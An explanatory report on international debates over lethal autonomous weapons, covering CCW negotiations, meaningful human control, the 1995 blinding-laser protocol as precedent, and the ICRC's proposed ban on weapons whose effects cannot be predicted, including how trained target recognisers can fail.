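# International debates on losing human control of autonomous weapons before they are deployed

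## What autonomous weapons are and where rules for them are discussed

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and engages a target without intervention by a human operator. Diplomats call such weapons lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss whether these weapons need their own rules. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on arms that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Much of their debate concerns what could go wrong with a weapon that finds its own targets, and how anyone could know this before the weapon is deployed.

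### Identify, select, engage

The verbs "identify", "select" and "engage" come from the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), here called the Group of Experts, in which state delegations draft possible rules. Its working draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers any combination of weapons and technology that can do all three without a human operator intervening. Roughly, to identify is to recognise something as a possible target, to select is to choose that particular object, and to engage is to apply force to it.

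*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes autonomous weapons with sensors that measure heat, movement, shape, sound or radio signals. When a reading fits a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle, it triggers a strike. This does not require artificial intelligence, since a landmine works the same way.

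The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, is a more elaborate case. It is a flying warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, and a crew can launch it without knowing where any target is. The Harpy searches for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives on a confirmed match. If the radar stops emitting, the Harpy breaks off its attack. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, discusses the weapon in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) and stresses how much people do beforehand. They judge that active hostile radars are lawful targets, fill the library, and set how close a match has to be. They leave the machine to choose which particular radar to attack.

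That choice separates autonomous weapons from similar technologies. A person on the ground fires the weapons of a remotely piloted drone. The British government told parliament in 2012 that every use of its Reaper drones' weapons depended on commands from the flight crew. The statement appears in *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British organisation Article 36. A homing missile steers itself, but towards an object that a person chose before launch, and the ICRC excludes this "locking on" from its definition. The definition also excludes software that only recommends targets, because a person still makes the decision. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI lists such decision-support systems as a separate use of the technology.

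The borders of the definition are not entirely clear. If a person orders a weapon to attack any tank within a certain area, the person has chosen the category but the weapon picks the tank, so the system counts as autonomous under the December draft. The exact wording stayed in dispute until September 2026. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. That would seem to include a weapon whose crew seldom switches on its autonomous mode. Delegates dropped the word "identify" in May 2025 and put it back that December. Sari considers including it a mistake, since people and machines share the work of identifying a target in every real system.

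### What "loss of human control" means

The phrase covers at least three different worries in this debate, and they call for different remedies.

One way to lose control of an autonomous weapon is for it to do something its users did not intend. Under the GGE on LAWS draft, states should reduce the risk of "unintended engagements" through understandable interfaces, clear instructions and training. Among the possible causes, the ICRC lists hardware and software flaws, hacking, spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals) and unforeseen interactions with other weapons, including the enemy's. Several of these rarely arise in peacetime, when no adversary is trying to cause them, so a clean test record is weaker evidence of reliability for a weapon than for a lift.

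A weapon can also work exactly as its designers planned and still strike something its users did not foresee. In an advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) warns that users likely will not know who or what the weapon will hit, or when and where. Better engineering does not remove this uncertainty, because a weapon whose users had already picked the specific target would not be autonomous. The dispute is over how much uncertainty is tolerable, across how large an area and for how long. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research observed in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) that a system may behave predictably at sea or in the air but differently in a city full of varied objects, and that a predictable action can have surprising results. Complex swarms are the extreme case. According to the ICRC, people could forecast their performance only as a range of probabilities.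 The proposed remedy is to restrict where, when and against what people use the weapon, and to prohibit any use whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit.

A human operator may be in charge on paper but exercise no real judgement, because they lack time or information or because they trust the machine. The GGE on LAWS draft calls for states to counter "automation bias", the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough scrutiny. The debate's best-known phrase, "meaningful human control", came from this concern.

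UNIDIR credits the phrase "meaningful human control" to Article 36, which was responding to British policy in April 2013. Ministers had promised that weapons would always be under human control. However, a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had said that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors was only a "small technical step" and would be legal if the controlling system properly applied the law. Article 36 replied that a human sets the parameters of every autonomous weapon's mission, so a promise of "human control" alone would not rule out any such weapon. It called for control over each individual attack. The operator should have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's likely effects, a deliberate human act should start the attack, and the people responsible should be held accountable for the outcome. Article 36 took the idea to Geneva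 that November in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2013), raising the question of when human control stops being meaningful. Moyes (2016), the organisation's managing partner, was still working on the answer three years later when he presented *Key elements of meaningful human control* to a meeting of CCW experts.

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly, partly because people could read it in different ways. For some, as UNIDIR noted, control means that an operator watches the system and makes every critical decision. Others think good design and reliable functioning provide enough control without anyone approving each attack. UNIDIR also cited the analyst Paul Scharre's observation that many existing weapons nobody objects to would fail one set of minimum standards proposed in Geneva in 2014. Twelve years later, Sari complained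 in the Lieber Institute article that the phrase frames the problem but gives little guidance in concrete cases. The UNIDIR paper contains a fair reply, that humanitarian law already uses undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering". But states have to agree at least roughly on what such a term excludes, and they have not done so for "meaningful". The Geneva drafts of 2024 to 2026 use "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead.

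### What the law already asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict, and the parties to the CCW accept that it applies to autonomous weapons. Most of the argument concerns three of its rules, which can all be illustrated with an example from the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). An army uses a civilian bus to move soldiers, and afterwards the bus returns to purely civilian use. Suppose that, while the soldiers are aboard, a commander activates an autonomous weapon with this kind of bus in its target profile, but the weapon doesn't find the bus until it is back in civilian use.

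Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. A bus is a lawful target while it serves the army and a protected civilian object once it no longer does. Its shape and heat are the same in both cases, so a commander who activates an autonomous weapon has to judge what the bus will be at the moment of the strike, which may be hours later.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. A bus carrying soldiers, for example, may have stopped beside a market. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, and there is no formula for weighing one against the other. Article 36 points out that nobody can say exactly when harm becomes excessive, and that lawyers and states disagree about which harms and advantages count.

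Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify the target, reduce harm to civilians, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. For the bus, the attacker must anticipate how its use might change and keep some way to detect a change or stop the weapon.

These judgements are hard enough for a pilot with one target in view, and the user of an autonomous weapon has to make them before there is any particular target. The ICRC concludes that users must satisfy themselves, when they activate the weapon, that any strike it could make would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active. Nobody could do this without tight limits on the weapon, so the ICRC wants autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, whose status is much less likely than a bus's to change before the strike. Judgements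 about people are harder still, because a soldier can surrender or be wounded between activation and strike and so become *hors de combat*, out of the fight and protected from attack.

Sari thinks this puts the judgement at the wrong moment, because the duty to verify applies to the specific object under attack. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish whether a sensor has detected a launcher or an ice-cream van, and at activation the weapon has not yet detected any object to check. Some of the checking has to happen afterwards, and a weapon that selects its own targets has to do it itself. Sari argues in the Lieber Institute article that if the law reserved every such determination for humans, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, and that the ICRC itself does not go that far.

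That leaves three options. The weapon can hand the decision back to a person, which slows the attack and defeats much of the purpose of using an autonomous weapon. It can make the assessment itself, though Sari reports wide agreement that current systems cannot make judgements of proportionality. Or its makers can program it to break off the attack whenever civilians or civilian objects might be harmed, which would make it significantly less useful. In the bus example, the ICRC's approach would rule out launching the weapon. Sari's would allow the launch if the weapon could be relied on to break off the attack and its users had good evidence of this beforehand.

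### The convention and its consensus rule

The CCW is a framework treaty, with general provisions in the convention itself and rules on particular weapons in separate protocols. Protocol II covers mines, Protocol III covers incendiary weapons and Protocol IV covers blinding lasers. Most states that want binding rules on autonomous weapons want another protocol.

A decision under the CCW passes only if no party objects, so majority support is not enough to open negotiations. In August 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of the convention's 128 parties as ready to open negotiations on the basis of the Group of Experts' draft. The rule can also block much smaller steps. The Group of Experts closed its 2020 round in April 2021 without a substantive report because its members could not agree on one, according to Digital Watch's overview of the talks, *GGE on lethal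 autonomous weapons systems*.

The argument for the rule is that it keeps the major military powers in the talks, since a treaty would not bind states that stayed out of it. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that the CCW was the best place for the subject and that taking it to another forum would be counterproductive, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The drawback is noncommittal wording. In 2023 the parties told the Group of Experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so that delegations could draft rules without agreeing whether the rules would be legally binding. Turkey relied on this in September 2026, when it accepted the text on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations, according to a United Nations transcript of that session.

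In 2013 the parties to the CCW agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts, and three meetings followed, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The CCW's 2016 review conference created the Group of Experts, which first met in November 2017 and received a mandate to draft elements of an instrument in 2023. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired this work, told the United Nations preparatory meeting that the work took 30 days of formal sessions between 2024 and 2026. The Group of Experts adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Seventh Review Conference considered the report in November and, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), gave the group two more years to work out an instrument, leaving open whether it would be binding.

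### Limits for weapons already in the field

Delegates have to set limits on machines whose behaviour in war is partly unknown. Countries already develop and use weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention, as The Express Tribune reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) when the September agreement became public. The ICRC counts mines, certain loitering munitions, close-in guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship, and active protection systems that defend vehicles in a similar way among these weapons.

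Experience with autonomous weapons comes from a narrow range of uses. Armed forces have mostly used autonomous weapons other than mines against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians. Many of these weapons stay fixed in one spot, and almost all have a supervisor who can intervene. Armed forces are now becoming more interested in swarms, AI in targeting, more kinds of target and more offensive roles. A good record of shooting down missiles over open water is weak evidence of how a mobile weapon would perform when attacking vehicles near a town.

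Forecasts of what autonomous weapons will be able to do have been uncertain. The British doctrine note of 2011, which Article 36 quotes at length, forecast that artificial intelligence would be able to handle distinction and proportionality in less than fifteen years. That period ended in 2026, and in August of that year Sari still described proportionality as beyond current systems. Elsewhere the note was more cautious. It described some autonomy as "probably achievable now" against easily distinguished targets in uncluttered surroundings, but expressed doubt that this would help much in cities.

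Governments are nonetheless basing their arguments largely on predictions. Russia told the United Nations meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for preventive restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm that humanitarian law exists to limit. The ICRC, by contrast, expects patterns of development and use to become hard to reverse once established. It argues that some of the most effective bans came before a weapon was in wide use, citing the 1868 declaration against certain exploding bullets and the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers.

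## The 1995 ban on blinding lasers, made before the weapon was used

Protocol IV of the CCW bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The convention's parties adopted it in October 1995, when a Chinese and an American laser were close to mass production. Blinding lasers are the usual example of a weapon outlawed before wide use, and supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite the ban. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, mostly because experts knew in advance what a blinding laser would do.

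### How the ban came about

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. The proposal made little headway for two decades. Louise Doswald-Beck, an ICRC lawyer who took part in the later negotiations, recalls that when Sweden and Switzerland raised the matter at an international Red Cross conference in 1986, a few states with an interest in such weapons objected, and most of the others thought the weapons were science fiction. Her *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) gives the fullest account of the negotiations.

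The ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. The first considered whether anyone was likely to manufacture the weapons and whether they would blind people. The second covered technical and medical questions. The third compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a rule argued that being blinded was better than being killed. Six scientists and 37 officials from 22 countries attended the fourth. They disagreed about whether existing law prohibited blinding soldiers with lasers, but the great majority wanted a specific rule and suggested a new CCW protocol.

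Governments were slower to take an interest. The CCW's first review conference was meant to tighten the rules on landmines, and it took up other issues only because Sweden kept pressing. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol on lasers. Only the United States opposed having one at all. Its military lawyers had concluded that blinding people intentionally was legal, Human Rights Watch reported that year.

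Doswald-Beck thinks two laser weapons helped the campaign for a ban, because officials could no longer assume that the problem lay in the distant future. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco marketed a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair, promising in a leaflet that it would "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. The US Army was about to buy the other weapon, the Laser Countermeasure System, which was mounted on an M16 rifle. Its maker described it as a device for jamming optical equipment, but it could permanently blind a person up to a kilometre away. Human Rights Watch published details of the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary in July. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened in Vienna, the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind and backed negotiations.

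The chair in Vienna set aside only four half-days for blinding lasers. The parties adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995, eight days after the US Army was ordered to stop its rifle-mounted laser, and it entered into force on 30 July 1998. In a press release that day, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the ICRC called this the first time since 1868 that states had outlawed a weapon before its deployment on the battlefield.

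It is nearly right to say that blinding lasers were banned before they were used. Doswald-Beck records that British warships carried a "Laser Dazzle Sight" in the early 1980s. Ratnasabapathy (1995), in *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now*, reported that a flash from an Iraqi bunker had blinded an American soldier in 1991, and that the ICRC counted the soldier among the weapon's first known victims. One press report does not establish what the flash was. But the ban came just before mass production, some years after the weapon was no longer hypothetical.

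### What the protocol forbids

Under Article 1, parties may not use laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision, meaning the naked eye or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. The ban applies even if blinding is only one of the weapon's combat functions. Negotiators added wording to say so because the American delegation took "specifically" to cover a weapon with several functions, while the French took it to mean "exclusively".

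The protocol also bars parties from transferring blinding lasers to anyone. Austria pushed for this because it feared that a party might pass the lasers to a state outside the protocol. Ten states wanted to ban production as well, but four objected, partly because a production ban would require verification, and negotiators left it out. The protocol does not provide for inspections, and the Federation of American Scientists points out that it does not prevent development or stockpiling either.

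Article 3 exempts blinding that is an incidental or collateral effect of the legitimate military use of lasers. Armies routinely use lasers to measure distances and mark targets, and Britain and the United States worried that soldiers could face war crimes charges over accidents. In return, Article 2 obliges parties to take feasible precautions against blinding people, including training. The exemption extends to lasers used against optical equipment, but a laser aimed at binoculars blinds whoever is looking through them without damaging the binoculars. Doswald-Beck argues that this would be deliberate blinding and therefore illegal, though a government could read the text differently.

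States could agree to the ban before the weapon was used because the harm followed from known physics and physiology. Scientists could establish without a war that a strong enough beam destroys part of the retina. They could also answer manufacturers who said their lasers only dazzled, since a laser that dazzles at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one. The injury is the same in a desert or a city, so one sentence about the weapon's purpose could cover every place an army might use it.

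Defining blindness still took some work. Delegates set the threshold for serious disability at 20/200 on the standard eye-chart scale, although a specialist had told them that the scale measures blurred vision and suits laser injuries poorly. The definition also required the loss of sight to be irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling.

### The argument from precedent

In November 2015 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic sent CCW delegates a memorandum, *Precedent for Preemption*, which proposed Protocol IV as a model for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons". It named five concerns common to both debates: humanity and public conscience, danger to civilians, proliferation, unclear law, and the protection of legitimate technology. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof replied within weeks in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*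 (2015), which drew on past weapons bans to list twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. She found that only one of them, an active civil society, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons.

The memorandum is most persuasive on unclear law. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that Russia and the United States still argue that existing law is enough. Governments disagreed in the same way about lasers and adopted a protocol anyway. Sweden believed that blinding lasers were already illegal, but argued that a general principle is not enough when people need a definite answer about a particular weapon. Sweden's argument applies at least as well to autonomous weapons, where lawyers dispute even at what point someone must judge an attack.

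The parallel also holds for proliferation, but only partly. The ICRC told the 1995 conference that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, and participants in its expert meetings had expected rich countries to keep their monopoly for 20 or 30 years at most. According to Human Rights Watch, this helped convince militaries that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon. But this reasoning applies best to weapons that armies can do without. Crootof notes that lasers that dazzle temporarily often serve the same military purpose, whereas autonomous weapons are uniquely effective where a person could not survive or react in time. A government that expects its rivals to have autonomous weapons has a reason to want its own, and a treaty without inspections, like Protocol IV, would do little to reassure it.

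The appeal to humanity applies less well to autonomous weapons than to lasers. It rests on the Martens Clause, a provision of humanitarian law that protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule covers them. The objection to lasers was to an injury, and the ICRC could put soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War on the cover of its brochure. A missile causes the same wound whether a person or a machine chose the target, so the objection to autonomous weapons has to be to how the target is chosen. Many people find this disturbing, but a photograph of a victim cannot show it.

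Danger to civilians was a secondary issue in 1995, though several states raised it. Lasers are not indiscriminate, and Doswald-Beck recalls that this made it harder to win support for the ban, because officials accepted limits to protect civilians far more readily than limits to protect soldiers. With autonomous weapons, by contrast, the fear that they will hit civilians wins support for a rule, but the risk depends on where and against what people use them, and a one-sentence ban cannot account for that.

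Human Rights Watch observes that Protocol IV did not impede legitimate technologies such as laser guidance and laser eye surgery, and expects that a ban on autonomous weapons would not restrict self-driving cars or remotely piloted drones. It is probably right about the cars. The line is much harder to draw among weapons, because autonomy is a function that the same munition may perform in one mode and not in another. Earlier that year, in *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), Crootof had complained that nobody had offered a coherent definition of autonomy for the law of armed conflict. In her reply to the memorandum, she argues that violations would be extremely hard to identify without an agreed definition.

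Crootof's best point is that governments knew what they were giving up when they banned blinding lasers, because the weapon's effects were "well-understood, predictable, and limited". Autonomous weapons have no characteristic effect, since similar sensors and software might guide a strike on a warship or on a bus. Governments therefore don't know how much harm they would prevent by renouncing them, or how much military advantage they would lose. Human Rights Watch concedes that autonomous weapons are a broad class that could transform warfare, and says this makes a ban more urgent. It may, but Crootof is right that it also makes states less willing to agree to one.

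Her list of conditions is less convincing as a forecast. In January 1995, blinding lasers would have done badly on state commitment because the United States opposed a ban, yet states agreed on a protocol nine months later. Another condition is that armed forces have not yet adopted the weapon, but she counts anti-personnel mines, which armies had used for decades, among the successful bans.

Crootof does not oppose regulation. She would have preferred a separate framework convention on autonomous weapons, but as a fallback she endorsed the memorandum's call for a group of experts, which the CCW's parties created a year later. Campaigners have also changed their position. A later report by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic accepts that "no single source constitutes a model response" and draws the elements of a treaty from several precedents.

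The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) also invokes Protocol IV, but it calls for a ban on only some autonomous weapons, including unpredictable ones and those that target people directly. The ban on targeting people is closer to Protocol IV, because designers decide whether a target profile describes people, much as they decided whether a laser was meant to blind.

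### Too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, described the general difficulty of controlling technology as a dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people could still change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so (the "prediction horn"). Once the harms are plain, change is slow and expensive (the "control horn"). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 nobody could have predicted the car's effects on air quality, and by the time everyone could see them, too many other things depended on cars.

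Blinding lasers largely avoided two problems that make weapons hard to regulate, since experts could predict the harm and no army yet relied on the lasers. Landmines, the main subject of the conference that adopted the laser ban, were already in wide use. The talks on mines broke down in Vienna and needed two more sessions in 1996.

Opponents of a treaty argue in Geneva that a rule written now would rest on guesses and might forbid weapons that turn out to spare civilians. A critic of Protocol IV makes a similar complaint about lasers in Just Security, noting that the ICRC had argued nothing could restore a blinded person's sight and that medicine has since made progress on doing so. Just Security's follow-up article, *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, points out that lasers that burn people to death remain lawful. The protocol's wording partly answers the medical point, because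 blindness that doctors could correct would no longer count as permanent. The rule can adjust in this way because it defines the weapon by its effect, whereas a rule that defined it by its technique would probably need amending.

The best reply to the objection that regulation is premature is that commanders face the same uncertainty as treaty negotiators. The law already requires attackers to weigh the expected harm, so a weapon too unpredictable to regulate is also too unpredictable to use lawfully. This supports limits on where and how armies use autonomous weapons until there is better evidence, but it is a weaker argument for permanently banning the whole class.

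Collingridge's remedy was to prefer "corrigible" decisions, where people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), list related strategies, such as keeping several technical options open. Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some forecast of future mistakes. In his view, most technologies fall between the two extremes of the dilemma, and people can make reliable predictions about them to some degree. That seems true of autonomous weapons, at least in simple surroundings. A CCW protocol, however, is not very corrigible, because fixing a badly drafted one would again require consensus.

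Supporters of a treaty stress that autonomous weapons will be harder to control later. Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the Group of Experts, told Reuters in March 2026 that with further delay "we will be overtaken by technological developments". In August the United Nations and the ICRC jointly urged governments to set limits before the weapons had "proliferated beyond control".

Opponents can reply that late rules have worked. The ICRC's own 2026 paper lists anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions among the weapons that treaties have successfully banned or restricted, and armies had used both widely before those treaties existed. The negotiators could therefore work from evidence of the weapons' effects. For mines, that evidence came from years of civilian casualties. According to Laser Focus World, those casualties had come to look like a gross failure of the 1980 convention by the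 time of the Vienna conference.

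## The Red Cross proposal to ban weapons whose effects cannot be predicted

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot foresee well enough. It made the proposal in May 2021 and still supports it, although by August 2026 it was ready to start negotiations on weaker wording. The ban would depend on how well people can predict a weapon's effects, whereas Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons bans blinding lasers because of the injury they cause. Applying the ICRC's ban would therefore require someone to assess, before a war, how well people can predict what a weapon will do in combat.

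### The wording

The ICRC had urged states since 2015 to agree on limits. On 12 May 2021 it recommended new binding rules, the first of which would "expressly" rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, defined as those whose design or manner of use means that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". It also recommended a ban on using autonomous weapons to target people and limits on all remaining autonomous weapons, including on how long and over how large an area they operate.

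In its position paper on humanitarian law, first published in October 2025, the ICRC recommends two separate bans, one on certain weapon designs and one on certain uses. A design ban outlaws the weapon everywhere, while a use ban outlaws only deployments where the user cannot foresee the effects, so the same weapon might be lawful elsewhere. As a benchmark for the ban on use, the ICRC says the user must be able to be "reasonably satisfied" that the attack will not be indiscriminate.

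The paper words its proposed ban inconsistently. Its formal recommendations have "understood, predicted and explained", so a weapon that falls short on any one of the three would be illegal. Its summary has "understood, predicted or explained", which in ordinary English covers only a weapon that falls short on all three. If a target-recognition program has an excellent record but nobody can explain why it picks the objects it does, the first wording bans it but the second probably does not. The inconsistency looks like a slip, but treaty drafters would have to choose one wording. In November 2026, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, used a third version, which would prohibit systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control, according to Edwards (2026) in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*.

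In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC asked states to keep a clause in the chair's draft that bans the use of an autonomous weapon where its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited as required by IHL" (international humanitarian law). It did not propose the 2021 wording again. It also asked states to keep a separate requirement that these weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The two additions it proposed, a ban on targeting people and a restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature, did not concern predictability.

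The ICRC defended the clause because it considered the draft a strong enough basis for negotiations and wanted to protect what delegations had already accepted. But the clause covers only the use of weapons, and it defines the forbidden use by reference to existing law. A government that thinks existing law allows a weapon could therefore accept the clause and keep the weapon.

### Why unpredictability would make a weapon unlawful

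Customary law already prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects as the law requires. The ICRC bases its proposal on this rule. A user can direct an autonomous weapon at a target only if they know what will set it off. If the weapon is so opaque that neither its user nor the lawyer who reviewed it can foresee its output, the ICRC calls using it "tantamount to blind firing".

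The rule on indiscriminate weapons concerns a weapon's normal or expected use. A separate rule prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and a weapon that is lawful under the first rule can still be used in an attack that violates the second. The ICRC's example is a weapon set to strike a certain type of troop carrier in a place where civilian vehicles could be expected to trigger it as well. The ICRC also says that activating the weapon without knowing what else might trigger it is an indiscriminate attack. On this view, the attack is unlawful even if the weapon hits only troop carriers.

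A commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will strike, where and when also cannot judge proportionality, which requires comparing the expected civilian harm with the military advantage. Both depend on those facts. The civilian harm includes indirect harm, such as the consequences of damaging a city's essential infrastructure.

How much the commander must foresee depends on what counts as one attack. A loitering weapon may strike several times over some hours, and lawyers disagree about whether that is one attack or many. The ICRC treats each engagement as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, much as the CCW's rules on mines apply from the moment someone lays the mine. Every possible strike must therefore be proportionate. But if several strikes serve a single objective, such as destroying the radars of one air-defence system, the ICRC accepts that the commander may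 judge the value of each in light of the whole operation. The operation must still have defined limits, so a commander could not justify an unlikely strike by the general value of having the weapon on patrol.

The argument is convincing for a weapon whose effects nobody can predict at all, but few armies would want one. Most real cases will involve partial knowledge. The law refers to the harm an attack "may be expected" to cause, and that expectation can be statistical. If a commander knows that a weapon errs once in 10,000 engagements, that error rate is useful even if nobody can tell which engagement will go wrong.

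The ICRC also has to explain why states need a new ban if unpredictable weapons are already illegal. It concedes that a rigorous legal review should already lead to many of the limits it proposes. But it argues, much as Sweden did about blinding lasers, that states interpret the existing rules differently and a treaty would settle on one interpretation. To do that, the ban would have to specify more than existing law does, and the clause in the August draft barely did.

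### Reliable, predictable, understandable

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Arthur Holland Michel, 2020), published by UNIDIR, is the standard introduction to the technical side. It starts from the idea that AI should do what people expect (predictability) and for reasons they can understand (understandability). Predictability has a technical sense and an operational one, which are easy to confuse.

A system is predictable in the technical sense if it is reliable, meaning that it keeps performing its task about as well as it did in tests. It is predictable in the operational sense if its users can foresee what it will do on a given mission and what effects that will have. A highly reliable weapon can still be hard to predict operationally.

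Suppose a hypothetical weapon recognises 95% of the tanks it passes over and mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank. Its users first send it over a stretch of desert with five tanks and 50 civilian vehicles. On average, it will correctly identify 4.75 tanks and mistake 0.05 civilian vehicles for tanks, which is about one mistake in every 20 missions. They then send it over a district with five tanks and 5,000 civilian vehicles. It will still identify an average of 4.75 tanks, but it will also mistake five civilian vehicles for tanks, so more than half of its strikes would hit civilians. The weapon performs exactly as it did in testing, but the district has 100 times as many civilian vehicles as the desert, which its users may not have known.

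Understandability is also distinct from predictability. A pressure mine is easy to understand, but nobody can predict who will step on it. Conversely, users may be able to predict a "black box", a program whose designers cannot explain how it reaches its answers, quite well if it has run for a long time without errors in steady conditions.

The best reason to insist on understanding a weapon, even one that works, comes from the ICRC's comparison with guided munitions. A soldier who knows that a bomb follows a laser beam also knows that smoke may defeat it. If the bomb navigates by satellite, the soldier worries about false satellite signals instead. Soldiers who understand the mechanism can tell which changes in conditions matter without having seen the bomb fail. With a black box, users may learn that mud on a vehicle's side matters only after the weapon has misread a muddy vehicle.

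This also helps answer a question raised in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026): whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. It probably can under conditions close to those in which people have tested it, since a good record is evidence that the weapon hits what its users aim at. Once conditions change, the record is much weaker evidence, and without an explanation users have little else by which to judge the weapon.

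Article 36 proposes a legal requirement of "explicability", which would rule out some kinds of system and give national reviewers something to examine. It notes that civilian law already imposes similar obligations on automated data processing. The ICRC uses the word "explained" to ask for much the same thing. The requirement could exclude the programs that recognise targets best, because these often seem to be the hardest to explain.

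### How a trained target recogniser goes wrong

Most of the worry about prediction comes from machine learning. Developers train a program to recognize tanks rather than writing a rule for what a tank looks like. They collect thousands of images, label each one "tank" or "not a tank", and run a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels.

Training a program to tell tanks from lorries rewards it for using any difference between the two sets of images, including accidental differences in how they were collected. If most of the tanks were photographed in open fields and most of the lorries on roads, the program will probably come to rely on the background. It will still do well when the developers test it on images held back from the same collection, because the backgrounds follow the same pattern. But when the weapon flies over a town where tanks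 are on the roads and lorries are in the fields, the background is misleading. The program computes a match score for any object, and the score may be high even for something unlike anything in its training images. If the score passes the threshold for a match, the weapon strikes.

Corvinák's *Lethal autonomy machine learning operation and predictability* (2025) states that predictions are accurate only if new data have similar characteristics to the training data. This condition is hard to rely on in war, because the enemy tries to change its appearance. In the UNIDIR report *Known Unknowns* (2021), Holland Michel concludes that autonomous systems will not always perform in the field as they did in testing, and that some of their failures are both inevitable and impossible to anticipate.

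More training images would not help with a case like the ICRC's bus, which looks the same whether or not it is carrying soldiers.

Corvinák notes that developers can update models over time to keep them accurate as conditions change, but the updated program is no longer the one that passed the tests. If the weapon updates itself during an operation, nobody is labelling the new images either. Suppose it treats every object it strikes as a confirmed target and learns from those examples. After it wrongly hits a delivery van, it becomes slightly more likely to classify the next van as a target, and the error can grow without anyone noticing.

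So a program that never changes becomes outdated as the war changes, but if it keeps learning, its test results become a less reliable guide to how it will behave. Armies can compromise by collecting data in the field, retraining the program at a base and testing it again before the weapon goes back. The ICRC objects most strongly to weapons whose functioning can change after an attack has begun, when there is no time for these steps. For other changes that affect how a weapon selects or engages targets, it says states must carry out a new legal review.

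Several systems together can also fail in a way that none of them would alone. For example, 20 drones might share what they detect, with each giving more weight to an object that the others have flagged. If one drone misidentifies a fire engine as a missile launcher, the other drones' confidence scores for that label rise, their agreement raises the first drone's score, and soon all 20 have high scores. Engineers who tested one drone at a time would never see this. Testing the group is much harder, since 20 drones that each either flag an object or don't can produce more than a million combinations. Testing against another country's swarm is harder still, because each side keeps its software secret.

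The ICRC concludes that complex swarms based on machine learning would likely be indiscriminate by nature, because people could know their performance only as probabilities. That reason is not enough to support the conclusion, since people also know where artillery shells will fall only as probabilities. The judgment should depend on how well testers have established the probabilities and how wide a range of outcomes they allow. A new swarm facing an unfamiliar enemy would do badly on both criteria, but more evidence could change that assessment.

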